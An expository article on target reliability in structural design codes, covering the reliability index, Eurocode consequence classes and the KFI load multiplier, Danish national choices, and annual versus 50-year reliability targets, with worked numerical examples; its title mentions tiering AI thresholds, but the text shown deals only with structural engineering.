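# Consequence classes and target reliability in structural codes, and what they offer for tiering AI thresholds

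## Limit states, failure probability and the reliability index

Structural codes for buildings and bridges specify the loads an engineer must assume, the strengths the engineer may count on, and the margin to leave between the two. No affordable margin rules out collapse, because nobody knows how much snow a roof will have to carry or exactly how strong the beams under it are. The committees that write modern codes therefore decide how small the chance of failure should be, then set the margins so that ordinary designs come close to that figure. This determines the target reliability, which in most codes rises with the harm a failure would do.

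In the Eurocodes, Europe's common structural design standards, reliability broadly means a structure's ability to meet its specified requirements throughout its service life, including comfort and durability as well as safety. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, distinguishes this from a narrower sense, which is the way engineers deal with uncertainty in design. Numerical measures of reliability refer to the narrower sense.

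### From limit state to failure probability

A calculation needs a sharp line between a structure that performs and one that does not, which engineers call a limit state. An ultimate limit state concerns collapse or other failure that endangers people or causes unacceptable loss, such as a floor beam snapping. A serviceability limit state concerns function, comfort or appearance, such as a beam sagging until the doors below it jam. Reliability theory counts passing either limit state as failure (van Den Eijnden, Knuuti and colleagues, 2024, *Reliability-based verification of limit states for geotechnical structures*). The targets that matter most for public safety concern collapse, so "failure" here means collapse unless serviceability is mentioned.

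In *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes the limit state with a function g of all the uncertain quantities. This limit state function equals zero exactly at the limit state. By the usual convention, it is positive while the structure holds and negative once it has failed. In the simplest case, g = R − S, where R is the strength and S is the load.

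Engineers treat R and S as random variables, each with an average and a spread, because neither is known exactly. The heaviest load on a roof differs from one winter to the next, and two deliveries of the same grade of timber differ in strength. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues also list less obvious sources of uncertainty: too few measurements to determine the shape of a distribution, and calculation models that only approximate how a structure behaves. The spread therefore reflects both real variation and lack of knowledge. The JCSS (Joint Committee on Structural Safety), an expert group that has worked on the groundwork for codes since 1972, accepts this mixture and interprets the resulting probabilities as degrees of belief. The calculation excludes gross human errors, which checking and supervision have to catch.

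Failure is then the event that load exceeds strength, and the failure probability is

Pf = P(R − S < 0),

always for a stated reference period, usually one year or 50 years.

The probabilities of interest are very small, and engineers usually put them on another scale, the reliability index β. The definition in JCSS's *Reliability* matches ISO's:

β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf), or equivalently Pf = Φ(−β),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the margin R − S follows a normal distribution, β has a plain reading: it is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero. A higher β means a safer design.

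| β | Pf, rounded | Pf, computed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 10⁻³ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3.7 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4.3 | 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4.7 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

In this range, cutting the failure probability tenfold raises β by roughly 0.5. Published tables round freely, so a difference of 0.1 in β between two documents may only reflect rounding. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, for instance, pairs a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ with a β of 4.2, which strictly corresponds to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

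### A model with one strength and one load

Real structures have many members and many ways to fail, but a very small model is enough to see how targets work. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, takes it from the engineer Rüdiger Rackwitz. The limit state function is

g = pR − S.

R and S both have a mean of 1, and the designer controls only p, which scales the strength. With p = 3, the average strength is three times the average yearly maximum load.

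Let R and S be independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow normal distributions. Let the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) be 0.15 for strength and 0.30 for the yearly maximum load. These values are illustrative, but both fall within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the JCSS associates with its normal class of design problems, with the load at the upper limit.

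Failure means pR < S, or equivalently ln p + ln R − ln S < 0. The left-hand side is normal, so we need only its mean and standard deviation to calculate the failure probability.

- The variance of ln R is ln(1 + 0.15²) = 0.0223, and that of ln S is ln(1 + 0.30²) = 0.0862. They add up to 0.1084, whose square root is 0.329.
- A lognormal variable with mean 1 has a logarithm whose mean is minus half its variance: −0.011 for strength and −0.043 for load. The difference is 0.032.

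Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

β = (ln p + 0.032) / 0.329.

For p = 3.0 this comes to about 3.43 (with the constants unrounded), and Pf is about 3 in 10,000 a year.

The same formula can be solved for p to find how much strength each level of reliability requires. The four values of β in the table require p of 2.69, 3.28, 3.99 and 4.55. From the lowest to the highest, strength rises by about 70 per cent while the failure probability falls by a factor of more than 700. Extra reliability therefore takes much less material than the fall in probability would suggest, at least when the uncertainties are this moderate.

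In this model, the most likely failure at p = 3 occurs when a load about 2.35 times the average yearly maximum acts on a structure with 78 per cent of its average strength. Neither value is extremely rare on its own. The load contributes more to the risk, accounting for about four-fifths of the total variance.

Köhler finds this crude model surprisingly flexible as a stand-in for much more complex problems, provided the design stays close to the economic optimum. But the absolute failure probabilities are sensitive to assumptions about the load. Raising the load's coefficient of variation to 0.40 while keeping p at 3 lowers β to 2.81 and makes failure about eight times as likely. Replacing the lognormal load with a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for yearly maxima, raises the failure probability from 3 to nearly 5 in 10,000. The model is therefore better suited to comparing designs than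 to predicting how many roofs will collapse.

### Three levels of decision

An engineer designing a building can use this theory in full, in part or only indirectly. ISO recognises three levels of approach, which van Den Eijnden and colleagues formulate as three versions of the same minimisation problem.

In a risk-informed decision, the engineer minimises the construction cost plus the failure probability times the cost of failure. A separate upper limit on Pf applies where lives are at stake. This is the only level at which anyone explicitly weighs the consequences of failure for the particular structure. It also needs the most data and expertise, and ISO notes that some national codes do not accept it.

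Reliability-based design leaves the cost of failure out of the calculation. The engineer looks for the cheapest structure whose failure probability Pf stays below a target that someone else has set, so that target has to reflect economic considerations as well as safety of life. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues see a use for the method in stores for hazardous substances and in the assessment of existing structures, which the standard margins were not meant for.

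In everyday practice, engineers use semi-probabilistic design, which doesn't require them to compute any probabilities. They start with characteristic values, which are deliberately cautious figures taken from the distributions of strength and load. In Köhler's worked case, the characteristic strength is the value that 95 per cent of the material exceeds, and the characteristic load is the value that the yearly maximum has a 2 per cent chance of exceeding. Partial factors add further caution. The engineer divides the characteristic strength by one factor, multiplies the characteristic load by another, and checks that the reduced strength is still at least as large as the increased load.

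In the model above, the characteristic strength is 0.774p and the characteristic load is 1.75. Suppose a code committee wants a β of 4.2. Partial factors of 1.04 on strength and 1.64 on load will do it:

0.774p / 1.04 ≥ 1.64 × 1.75, so p ≥ 3.86.

Putting 3.86 back into the formula for β returns 4.2. The factors come from the most likely failure point for that β, where strength is 0.745 of its mean and load 2.88 times its mean. Dividing 0.774 by 0.745 gives the factor on strength, and dividing 2.88 by 1.75 gives the factor on load. The general rule for a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ is a design value of μ + αβσ. The weight α reflects how much of the total uncertainty the variable contributes, and it is negative for strengths. (For lognormal variables the rule applies to the logarithms.)

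A real code cannot tailor its factors like this because one set has to serve a large family of structures, some dominated by their own weight and others by wind or snow. Individual designs therefore land above or below the target, and calibration means choosing factors that bring the family close to it. The more detailed levels serve to calibrate the simpler ones. This leads to Köhler's division of labour, with semi-probabilistic rules for usual situations, reliability-based design where the uncertainties are unusual, and risk-informed decisions where both uncertainties and consequences are exceptional.

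### Four documents and whom they bind

EN 1990 sets out the basis of design for all the other Eurocodes. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN), whose members are the national standards bodies, issues it. Two generations are now in use. EN 1990:2002 belongs to the first. The second has separate parts for new structures (EN 1990-1) and existing structures (EN 1990-2), according to the Joint Research Centre's *Second generation of Eurocode EN 1990*. CEN requires its members to publish the new Eurocodes as national standards and to withdraw conflicting ones by 30 March 2028. In the United Kingdom, the first generation still applies until that date unless the relevant authority specifies otherwise, according to the standards body BSI.

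These duties fall on standards bodies. Whether an individual designer must follow EN 1990 depends on national regulations and the contract. Countries also control the safety level, because CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), the draft of the new EN 1990 that went out for comment, leaves many values, including target reliabilities, to a National Annex that each country writes.

ISO 2394, which sets out ISO's general principles, is the source of the three levels. It is intended partly for the committees that write national and international codes, and it does not by itself bind designers. ISO reviewed the 2015 edition in 2026 and confirmed it as current. The JCSS Probabilistic Model Code has even less formal standing. It calls itself a first attempt at a consistent set of rules for probabilistic design and is meant for engineers willing to try the approach. It has influence through other documents, such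 as ISO 2394, which names it as one of the works that describe the standard's method.

ASCE 7, published by the American Society of Civil Engineers, is the main American loading standard. The 2022 edition, *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*, covers dead loads, wind, snow, earthquakes and several other hazards. It gains legal force when the International Building Code, a model code, adopts it by reference and a state or city then enacts the model code or amends its own. Houston's council passed an ordinance in October 2023 to replace the 2016 edition with the 2022 one from 1 January 2024, according to the Houston Permitting Center's *Amendments to the 2021 Houston Building Code & Residential Code* (2023).

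ISO asks for specific adaptation where failure could have extreme consequences, such as in nuclear power plants. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre likewise notes that nuclear installations and dams might need provisions beyond the Eurocodes.

The formula for β does not account for who is inside the structure. A barn and a concert hall built with p = 3 have the same β of 3.43 and the same yearly chance of failure, 3 in 10,000. But the barn may fall on a tractor and some hay, while the concert hall could fall on an audience of a thousand. The JCSS lists agricultural structures among those with minor consequences of failure and theatres among those with large ones. The formula does not explain why β should be higher for the concert hall, or by how much.

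## Eurocode consequence classes and the load multiplier KFI

EN 1990 classifies structures, such as barns and concert halls, by the harm their failure would cause. The 2002 edition lists four factors that should influence the level of reliability: how a structure could fail, the consequences of failure, public aversion to failure, and the expense of reducing the risk. Köhler points out that only the consequences are formally graded. Some other documents use the expense of reducing the risk as a second criterion.

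### From the building to the multiplier

The procedure is in Annex B of EN 1990:2002. The annex is informative, so each country decides whether its designers should use it.

The designer first judges how serious the loss of life would be and how serious the economic, social or environmental losses would be. Both are rated in words such as "medium" and "considerable", without needing numbers, and the worse of the two decides the consequence class. A building belongs in CC3 if the loss of life would be high or the other losses very great, and in CC1 only if the loss of life would be low and the other losses small or negligible. A remote, unstaffed warehouse that holds a national museum's reserve collection could therefore be in CC3, even though its collapse might hurt nobody.

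The consequence class leads to a reliability class, a target reliability and a multiplier on the loads:

| Consequence class | Examples in EN 1990:2002 | Reliability class | Target β, 50 years | Pf over 50 years | KFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1, low | Greenhouses, farm buildings that people do not normally enter | RC1 | 3.3 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| CC2, medium | Homes, offices | RC2 | 3.8 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 |
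| CC3, high | Grandstands, concert halls | RC3 | 4.3 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 |

(The code also gives targets for a one-year period, which have higher values of β.)

KFI applies only to unfavourable loads, those that push the structure towards failure. The weight of a roof is unfavourable for the columns underneath it, but favourable when the danger is wind lifting the roof off. In that case, the engineer multiplies the wind load by KFI but not the weight.

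Take a floor with a permanent load of 3 kilonewtons per square metre and an imposed load of 2 from people and furniture. (A kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms.) The standard Eurocode partial factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. In an office building, the floor must carry

1.35 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 7.05 kN/m².

KFI raises the floor's design load to 7.76 in a concert hall and lowers it to 6.35 in a storage barn, so the same floor needs 22 per cent more strength in the hall. The engineer applies KFI without having to calculate a failure probability.

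Designers can reach a higher class through measures other than KFI, such as stricter supervision of design and construction. A note in Annex B says these measures are generally preferred for RC3.

### Parts with a class of their own

EN 1990:2002 lets the designer classify either a whole structure or its components. In a concert hall, for example, a door lintel could be in a lower class than a main roof truss, because a broken lintel will not kill the audience. Köhler adds that the importance of a failure mode also counts, so two failure modes of one structure could belong to different classes.

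Danish Standards' *National Annex to Eurocode 0* (2021) gives the clearest guidance. It separates the main structure, whose failure would have considerable consequences for the entire building, from everything else. Members outside the main structure, such as stairways, balconies, independent decks and roofs, can often go into a lower class. Partitions, lintels and cladding go into CC1.

A structure's surroundings can also raise its class. In the Danish annex, the consequences for neighbouring structures can determine the class. A silo far from any town is in CC1, whereas a large silo near an urban area is in CC3.

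### Five classes in the new EN 1990

The second generation of Eurocodes adds a class at each end of the scale. CEN's *prEN 1990 Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), the draft of the new standard, keeps CC1 to CC3 with almost the same descriptions. CC4 is for failures that would cause "extreme" loss of life or injury, or "huge" losses of other kinds. CC0 is for failures where loss of life or injury would be "very low" and other losses "insignificant". The draft states explicitly that the worse of the two judgements decides the class, and it lets each country substitute its own descriptions.

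The Eurocodes name a class CC4 but do not give a complete set of design rules for it. They cover CC1 to CC3, and CEN warns that structures in CC4 can need additional provisions. CEN's scope for the new earthquake code, EN 1998-1-1, excludes CC4 from the general rules. A designer who puts a structure in CC4 has therefore mainly established that the ordinary method is insufficient. The old scheme had no class above CC3. The Danish annex, for example, lists dams whose failure would cause considerable damage in CC3, alongside grandstands, with the same multiplier of 1.1.

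For CC0, designers may follow the Eurocodes or use alternative provisions. The class can also include parts of a building that are not structural members. The new standard's examples include suspended ceilings, wall cladding, partitions and lift equipment (Formichi, 2025, *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*). The standard defines such elements partly by their low consequences of failure, so the classification of consequences now partly determines what counts as structure.

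In the new EN 1990, the consequence factor kF replaces KFI. Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for the standard, reports that the factor now appears directly in the table of partial factors to make its use clearer. The clause on CC0 keeps the draft's wording, but a note on national choice has changed. The draft let countries set "minimum reliability levels", while the later text refers only to "reliability levels". The 50-year value of 3.8 remains the central reference.

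CEN approved the new standard in January 2023 and amended it in March 2026. The amendment, which affects the rules for towers, masts and chimneys, among other things, is included in the British edition, BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026). Engineers may combine the two generations of Eurocodes until the first is withdrawn in 2028, but BSI urges them to do so only if they are satisfied that the combination gives at least the minimum reliability of the first-generation codes and their UK annexes.

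### What Denmark changes

Countries can alter more than the value of a factor. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the first-generation code, explains that the national choice may concern a value, a class, a method or an application rule. Denmark uses this freedom widely. It makes Annex B binding, with modifications, and it varies KFI according to what the engineer is checking:

| Check in the 2021 Danish annex | CC1 | CC2 | CC3 |
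|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the structure or the ground (STR/GEO) | 0.9, but 1.0 for geotechnical structures | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Loss of balance or uplift (EQU/UPL) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A Danish barn can thus have weaker beams than an office, but its lower consequence class does not reduce the resistance required against overturning or the strength required of its foundations. Before 2021, Danish designers had to put every foundation in CC2, even under a CC1 building. The 2021 revision allowed foundations in CC1 but kept their KFI at 1.0 in the strength check, the same value as before.

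In some Danish load combinations for structures that hold back soil or groundwater, the engineer applies KFI to the partial factors on strength instead of to the loads, which reduces the strength the engineer may assume in the design. KFI does not appear in the combinations for fire, other accidents and earthquakes. Comparisons between countries therefore need to identify the load combination each value belongs to. Bygningsreglementet's *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2024* (2024), the newer Danish annex, still includes KFI in the check for loss of balance.

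Denmark also sets lower reliability levels than EN 1990 recommends. Its minimum β for one year is 3.8, 4.3 and 4.7 in the three classes, so a Danish concert hall has to reach the β that EN 1990 recommends for an ordinary office block. Both Denmark and EN 1990 use a multiplier of 1.1 for the hall. The same KFI can evidently accompany different targets, so it is unclear how closely the two are connected.

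### How much reliability the multiplier adds

The model from the first section gives a rough estimate of how KFI changes β. In that model, a CC2 design that just meets its partial factors has p = 3.86 and β = 4.2. Multiplying the design load by KFI multiplies the required p by the same factor, which changes β by ln(KFI) / 0.329.

| Class | KFI | Required p | Yearly β | Yearly Pf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
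| CC1 | 0.9 | 3.47 | 3.88 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CC2 | 1.0 | 3.86 | 4.20 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CC3 | 1.1 | 4.24 | 4.49 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each step in KFI changes β by about 0.3, but the targets for neighbouring classes are 0.5 apart. Moving from CC2 to CC3 cuts the probability of failure by a factor of nearly four, while the 50-year targets require a factor of more than eight. The CC3 multiplier would have to be about 1.18 to raise β by the full 0.5.

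For wind, it makes little difference that the model uses yearly loads while these targets cover 50 years. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, use a coefficient of variation of 0.14 for the strongest wind load in 50 years, plus 0.26 for errors in the model that converts wind into load. Together these give about 0.30, the value in the shared model, so the step in β is again about 0.3.

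Uncertainty in the load matters far more. A multiplier of 1.1 adds the full 0.5 to β if the load's coefficient of variation is about 0.12, but only 0.23 if it is 0.40. A 10 per cent margin makes less difference when the load could easily be 50 per cent higher than expected. KFI therefore raises β most for heavy structures whose main load is their own weight, and least for light ones exposed to wind or snow.

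Köhler's case study finds the same shortfall in a more realistic setting. He designed members of structural steel, reinforced concrete and glulam (timber glued together in layers) with the Eurocode's partial factors, then calculated their yearly reliability with KFI at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The mix of permanent load and variable load, such as wind, ranged from entirely permanent to entirely variable. The permanent load had a coefficient of variation of 10 per cent and the variable load 40 per cent. Material strength varied by 7 per cent for steel, 15 for glulam and 17 for concrete, and he also allowed for errors in the strength models.

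In all three materials, KFI produced smaller differences in reliability between the classes than their targets imply. Köhler notes that the differences would be larger if the loads varied less, as they do in the simple model. He also found that changing the mix of permanent and variable load shifted β by about 1.0, which is the full difference between the RC1 and RC3 targets. The proportion of wind to self-weight can therefore affect reliability more than the consequence class does. The absolute reliability levels also fell below the code's targets, but they depend heavily on the assumed distributions, which Köhler's draft note describes as only indicative. The comparison between classes is less sensitive to these assumptions because they are the same for all three.

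Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen examined a much larger set of designs, all with the ordinary partial factors and no adjustment for class. Their 810 cases cover nine combinations of material and failure mode, from steel beams to pile foundations, under wind, snow and imposed loads. They compared the three formulas for combining loads that the new EN 1990 offers:

- Formula 8.12 applies the full partial factors to the permanent and variable loads at once. The average 50-year β is 3.74, after weighting by how common each type of design is.
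- Formula 8.13 uses the more severe of two combinations, one with a reduced variable load and the other with a reduced permanent load. The average is 3.51.
- Formula 8.14 is similar, except that one of its two combinations leaves out variable loads entirely. The average is 3.48.

Each country chooses one of these formulas, as it did with the first-generation formulas. The choice moves the average by up to 0.26, almost as much as one step of KFI in the shared model. Two countries could therefore use the same class and KFI for a building and still differ by nearly one step. Köhler and colleagues caution that the absolute values rest on many assumptions, and nobody has reported more failures in the countries with the less demanding formulas.

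The scatter around these averages is larger still. Under formula 8.12, β ranges from 2.4 to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.46. If CC3 designs had the same scatter around an average 0.3 higher, and both groups were normally distributed, a randomly chosen CC2 design would have a higher β than a randomly chosen CC3 design about one time in three. With a full step of 0.5, this would still happen more than one time in five.

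KFI is still useful because, for a given material and mix of loads, a multiplier of 1.1 always makes the member safer than a multiplier of 1.0. But it cannot guarantee that every concert hall has a higher β than every office block, and the neat spacing of the β targets suggests more precision than the method has. KFI also covers only the consequence class's effect on the ordinary strength calculation, while the class can also govern supervision and the measures against disproportionate collapse.

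### Buildings near a boundary

The class descriptions offer little help with borderline cases because EN 1990 does not specify how many deaths separate "medium" from "high". Designers therefore rely on the examples, which differ between documents.

The Danish annex puts a multi-storey building in CC3 if people often occupy it, as with homes and offices, and its top floor is more than 12 metres above the ground. A six-storey block of flats with 3-metre storeys is in CC3 because its top floor is at 15 metres. EN 1990:2002 lists residential buildings under CC2. EN 1991-1-7, the Eurocode for accidental loads such as explosions, also puts the block in CC2. Its criteria, as reproduced in Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe*, place flats and hotels of five to 15 storeys in CC2b, the upper of two risk groups within CC2. The same block therefore gets a KFI of 1.1 in Denmark and 1.0 under the Eurocode's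 own examples.

A measurable threshold like the Danish one lets two engineers reach the same answer, but a small change in height can cause a jump in design loads. With five storeys of exactly 3 metres, the top floor is at 12 metres and the block is in CC2. Add 5 centimetres to each storey and the block moves to CC3, where its design loads are 10 per cent higher. The number of residents, and presumably the number of likely deaths, has not changed. Other Danish criteria use words such as "large spans", "many people" and "only occasionally" instead of a sharp threshold, which leaves the designer to decide how large, how many and how often.

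A building's use can also change after construction. If a farmer turns a storage barn into a wedding venue, people no longer enter it "only occasionally". The beams may have been designed with a KFI of 0.9, and a new assessment might call for 1.0 or even 1.1. Similarly, a town can grow towards a mast that stood in open country when the designer put it in CC1.

Finer classes would make the jumps smaller. The new EN 1990 lets the other Eurocodes divide CC1, CC2 and CC3 into upper and lower sub-classes, and the new Eurocode 8, which covers earthquakes, does so for CC3. In Eurocode 8, the class determines how rare an earthquake the designer must assume. The Joint Research Centre's *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025) lists the return periods for buildings in the check against near collapse as 800 years in CC1, 1,600 in CC2, 2,500 in CC3-a and 5,000 in CC3-b, unless a country chooses otherwise.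 Without CC3-a, the return period would jump from 1,600 years to 5,000 at the upper boundary of CC2. But splitting CC3 adds a boundary on which designers and authorities have to agree.

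## Annual and lifetime targets

The CC2 design in the shared model has a yearly β of 4.2, which can't be compared directly with the Eurocode's CC2 target of 3.8 because that target covers 50 years. The design's failure probability is 1.3 in 100,000 a year, or nearly 7 in 10,000 over 50 years, which corresponds to a 50-year β of 3.2. This is below the CC2 target and also below the lower 50-year target for buildings such as barns.

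A β has no definite meaning without a reference period. De Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, calculate that one typical structure has a β of 3.80 over 50 years and 4.62 for the first year alone. Köhler therefore uses the same reference period for a design's β and the target it has to meet.

The reference period also differs from the design working life, which is how long the owner expects to use the structure without major repair. In *Target reliability levels in present standards* (2014), Holický, Marková and Sýkora trace much confusion to this difference. EN 1990:2002 suggests working lives of 10 to 100 years, but gives targets only for reference periods of one year and 50 years and doesn't link them to the working life.

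### Converting between one year and 50

Suppose the failure probability is Pf,1 in every year, and that what happens in one year has no bearing on any other. The structure survives one year with probability 1 − Pf,1 and n years in a row with probability (1 − Pf,1)ⁿ. The probability that it fails at some point in those n years is

Pf,n = 1 − (1 − Pf,1)ⁿ.

For probabilities this small, the result is almost exactly n times Pf,1.

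Dividing the 50-year failure probability for CC2, 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, by 50 gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or a β of 4.68. CEN's 2020 draft rounds this to 4.7 and sets one-year targets of 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2 for CC1, CC2 and CC3. These evenly spaced targets differ slightly from the exact conversions of the 50-year targets, which are 4.27, 4.68 and 5.10. For CC3, the one-year target is stricter than the 50-year target, because meeting 5.2 every year would keep the 50-year failure probability to about 5 in a million, while the 50-year target allows 8.5 in a million.

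Some loads, such as furniture and stored goods on an office floor, may stay in place for a long time, so a floor that can carry them this year can probably carry them next year. Holický and colleagues allow for this by treating failures as independent only between blocks of k years, which changes the exponent from n to n/k. They suggest a k of 5 to 10 where long-lasting imposed loads dominate. Köhler and colleagues likewise assume a new imposed load every five years, but new wind and snow loads every year. With k = 5, a 50-year period contains ten independent trials instead of 50, and a 50-year β of 3.8 corresponds to a one-year β of about 4.3.

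### Strength persists from year to year

A roof's maximum snow load varies from winter to winter, but its beams stay the same. If the builder used weak timber, the roof is weak every year. Its self-weight and any error in the engineer's model of how it carries load also stay the same from year to year. Weak roofs tend to fail early, so the roofs still standing after 20 winters are, on average, stronger than all those originally built.

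The relevant quantity is the conditional failure rate. JCSS's *Annex B* defines it as the probability that a structure fails in a short interval, given that it has survived until then, divided by the length of the interval. If the structure does not deteriorate and its loads do not grow, persistent uncertainties make this rate fall as the structure ages.

How strongly the years depend on each other can be worked out from the weights α in the first section, also called sensitivity factors. Near the most likely failure point, each uncertain variable contributes a share α² to the variance of the safety margin, and the shares add up to one. The margins in two different years have in common only the variables that keep their values. Their correlation is therefore

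ρ = Σ αᵢ²,

where the sum covers only those persistent variables.

The shared model keeps strength fixed from year to year and draws a new load each year. Strength accounts for about a fifth of the variance, so the correlation between years, ρ, is 0.21. The 50-year failure probability of the CC2 design is 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 1 per cent lower than under full independence. The simple formula, which assumes independent years, therefore works well when the load is this variable.

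If we swap the two coefficients of variation, giving strength 0.30 and the yearly load 0.15, ρ rises to 0.79. A slightly higher p of 4.12 keeps the first-year β at 4.2. The 50-year failure probability drops to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 40 per cent of what the formula for independent years gives. By year 50, the yearly failure probability of a surviving structure is a quarter of its first-year value.

Correlation between years has to be high before it matters much. In the typical structure of de Vries and colleagues, strength and its model error contribute 0.43 to ρ, the permanent load 0.05 and the persistent part of the variable load 0.09, for a total of 0.57. The first-year β of 4.62 is nevertheless only 0.06 below the value for independent years. Failure in such a structure usually requires an exceptional load, and an exceptional load in one year does not make one more likely in other years.

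At the other limit, ρ equals 1 and nothing varies from year to year. A structure that survives its first year then survives every later year, so Pf,n equals Pf,1 and the one-year and 50-year β are the same. Masonry, foundations and underground structures can come close to this limit, according to Holický and colleagues.

### Why the one-year targets are an upper bound

CEN's draft describes its one-year values as a theoretical upper bound on the β obtained by converting a 50-year target to one year. If a structure does not deteriorate and failures in different years are independent, 2 per cent of the 50-year failure probability falls in each year. If they are dependent, more of the same 50-year probability falls in the first year, which lowers the first-year β. For CC2, the one-year equivalent of 3.8 over 50 years therefore lies between 3.8 and 4.7. CEN notes that wind-dominated structures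 with little variation in strength approach the upper end.

Holický and colleagues prefer to treat a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years as equivalent to 4.5 for one year, because full independence between years is unrealistic. The one-year value of 4.5 implies about 21 independent trials in 50 years.

De Vries and colleagues calculated where actual bridges fall between the limits. They modelled a 50-metre span as a concrete bridge, with self-weight making up 70 per cent of the load, and as a steel bridge, with self-weight making up 30 per cent. Strength, self-weight and model errors stayed constant over time, while the maximum traffic load varied from year to year. They set the average strength so that each bridge exactly met its 50-year target, then calculated the failure probability for increasingly long reference periods. They used the increase from one period to the next to find the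 failure probability in each year for bridges that had survived until then.

In both versions, failure was most likely in the first year. The concrete bridge in the middle class had a first-year β of 4.3, so the first year accounted for about 12 per cent of its 50-year failure probability. Most of the uncertainty was present from the start, because the yearly traffic maximum varied by only about 7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for strength and 17 per cent for the error in the traffic model.

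Metal fatigue has the opposite pattern, because each passing lorry adds a little damage. De Vries and colleagues simulated many fictional steel bridges, each with its own fatigue strength and traffic, and recorded the year in which each one failed. The last year was now the most dangerous. Their lowest yearly β for each case was:

| Class | 50-year target | Draft Eurocode, one year | Concrete bridge | Steel bridge | Steel bridge, fatigue | Proposed annual target |
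|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The proposed annual target for each class is the lowest result in that class, so that existing designs would not fail a new requirement. The three values match the one-year minimums in the Danish annex. For bridges like these, the Danish minimums correspond to about the same reliability as the Eurocode's 50-year targets, although they are lower than its one-year targets.

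### A 10-year and a 100-year building

The choice of period affects people most when a structure's working life is far from 50 years. Take two CC2 buildings, one meant to last 10 years and the other 100. A fixed annual target requires the same yearly failure probability of both. A fixed lifetime target requires the same probability over each building's whole life. If both rules agree for a 50-year building and the years are independent, the requirements are:

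| Rule | Working life | Yearly Pf | Lifetime Pf | Yearly β | Required p in the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual target | 10 years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.68 | 4.52 |
| Fixed annual target | 100 years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.68 | 4.52 |
| Fixed lifetime target | 10 years | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.34 | 4.04 |
| Fixed lifetime target | 100 years | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.82 | 4.74 |

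Under the lifetime rule, a person who works for a year in the 10-year building runs ten times the risk of someone who does so in the 100-year building. The owner of the 10-year building can build it with about 11 per cent less strength than the annual rule would require. The annual rule protects both workers equally, but the 100-year building is then ten times as likely as the 10-year building to collapse at some point in its life.

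Ten short-lived buildings might also occupy the same site one after another. Under the lifetime rule, the chance of a collapse on the site within a century is about 7 in 10,000, compared with 0.7 in 10,000 for a single 100-year building. Under the annual rule, both chances are 1.4 in 10,000, but only if the years are independent. Where strength is the main uncertainty, each new building has a new, untested strength. In the model with the swapped coefficients and a first-year β of 4.2, the chance of at least one collapse in a century is 9 in 10,000 for ten successive buildings and about 4 in 10,000 for a single building.

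### Arguments for an annual standard

Existing structures provide the strongest practical reason for annual targets. A bridge at the end of its design life may stay in use for 5 more years or 40, and a 50-year target suits neither case. *Target reliability of new and existing structures*, by Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder in the journal *Heron*, sets out a general framework in which the target does not depend on the working life. The framework uses economic optimisation to derive annual failure rates from the cost of extra reliability, the consequences of failure, and the uncertainty in load and strength. It covers new structures and existing ones that are deteriorating.

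De Vries and colleagues add two safety arguments for annual targets. Limits on the risk to an individual usually apply per year, and the Dutch standard for existing structures starts from a maximum of 1 in 100,000 per year. A structure can also meet a lifetime target despite being much more dangerous in some years than in others. If corrosion or fatigue concentrates a 50-year failure probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the last five years, the yearly risk in that period is ten times the 50-year average. An annual target prevents this only if it applies to the worst year. CEN's draft requires designers to meet the one-year target in every year of the working life, which they can show with one analysis covering all the years.

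Roubos (2019), in *Enhancing reliability-based assessments of quay walls*, also prefers annual targets for structures where soil strength is a major uncertainty. He finds that the failure rate of quay walls changes over time, while design codes implicitly treat it as constant. His annual targets are therefore lower than those in the Eurocode or ISO 2394. Decades of good service make it more likely that the soil is strong, while corrosion weakens the steel. A one-year period lets the engineer include both effects. Because corrosion is slow near the harbour bottom, where the stresses are highest, Roubos expects that many old quay walls can safely stay in use longer.

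Moving to annual targets need not change the design of ordinary members. For de Vries and colleagues' typical structure, β rises from 3.80 to 4.62 when the reference period shrinks from 50 years to one, but the most likely failure point barely moves. The partial factor on the variable load falls from 1.59 to 1.49 and the one on strength rises from 1.21 to 1.25. They consider these differences small enough to ignore.

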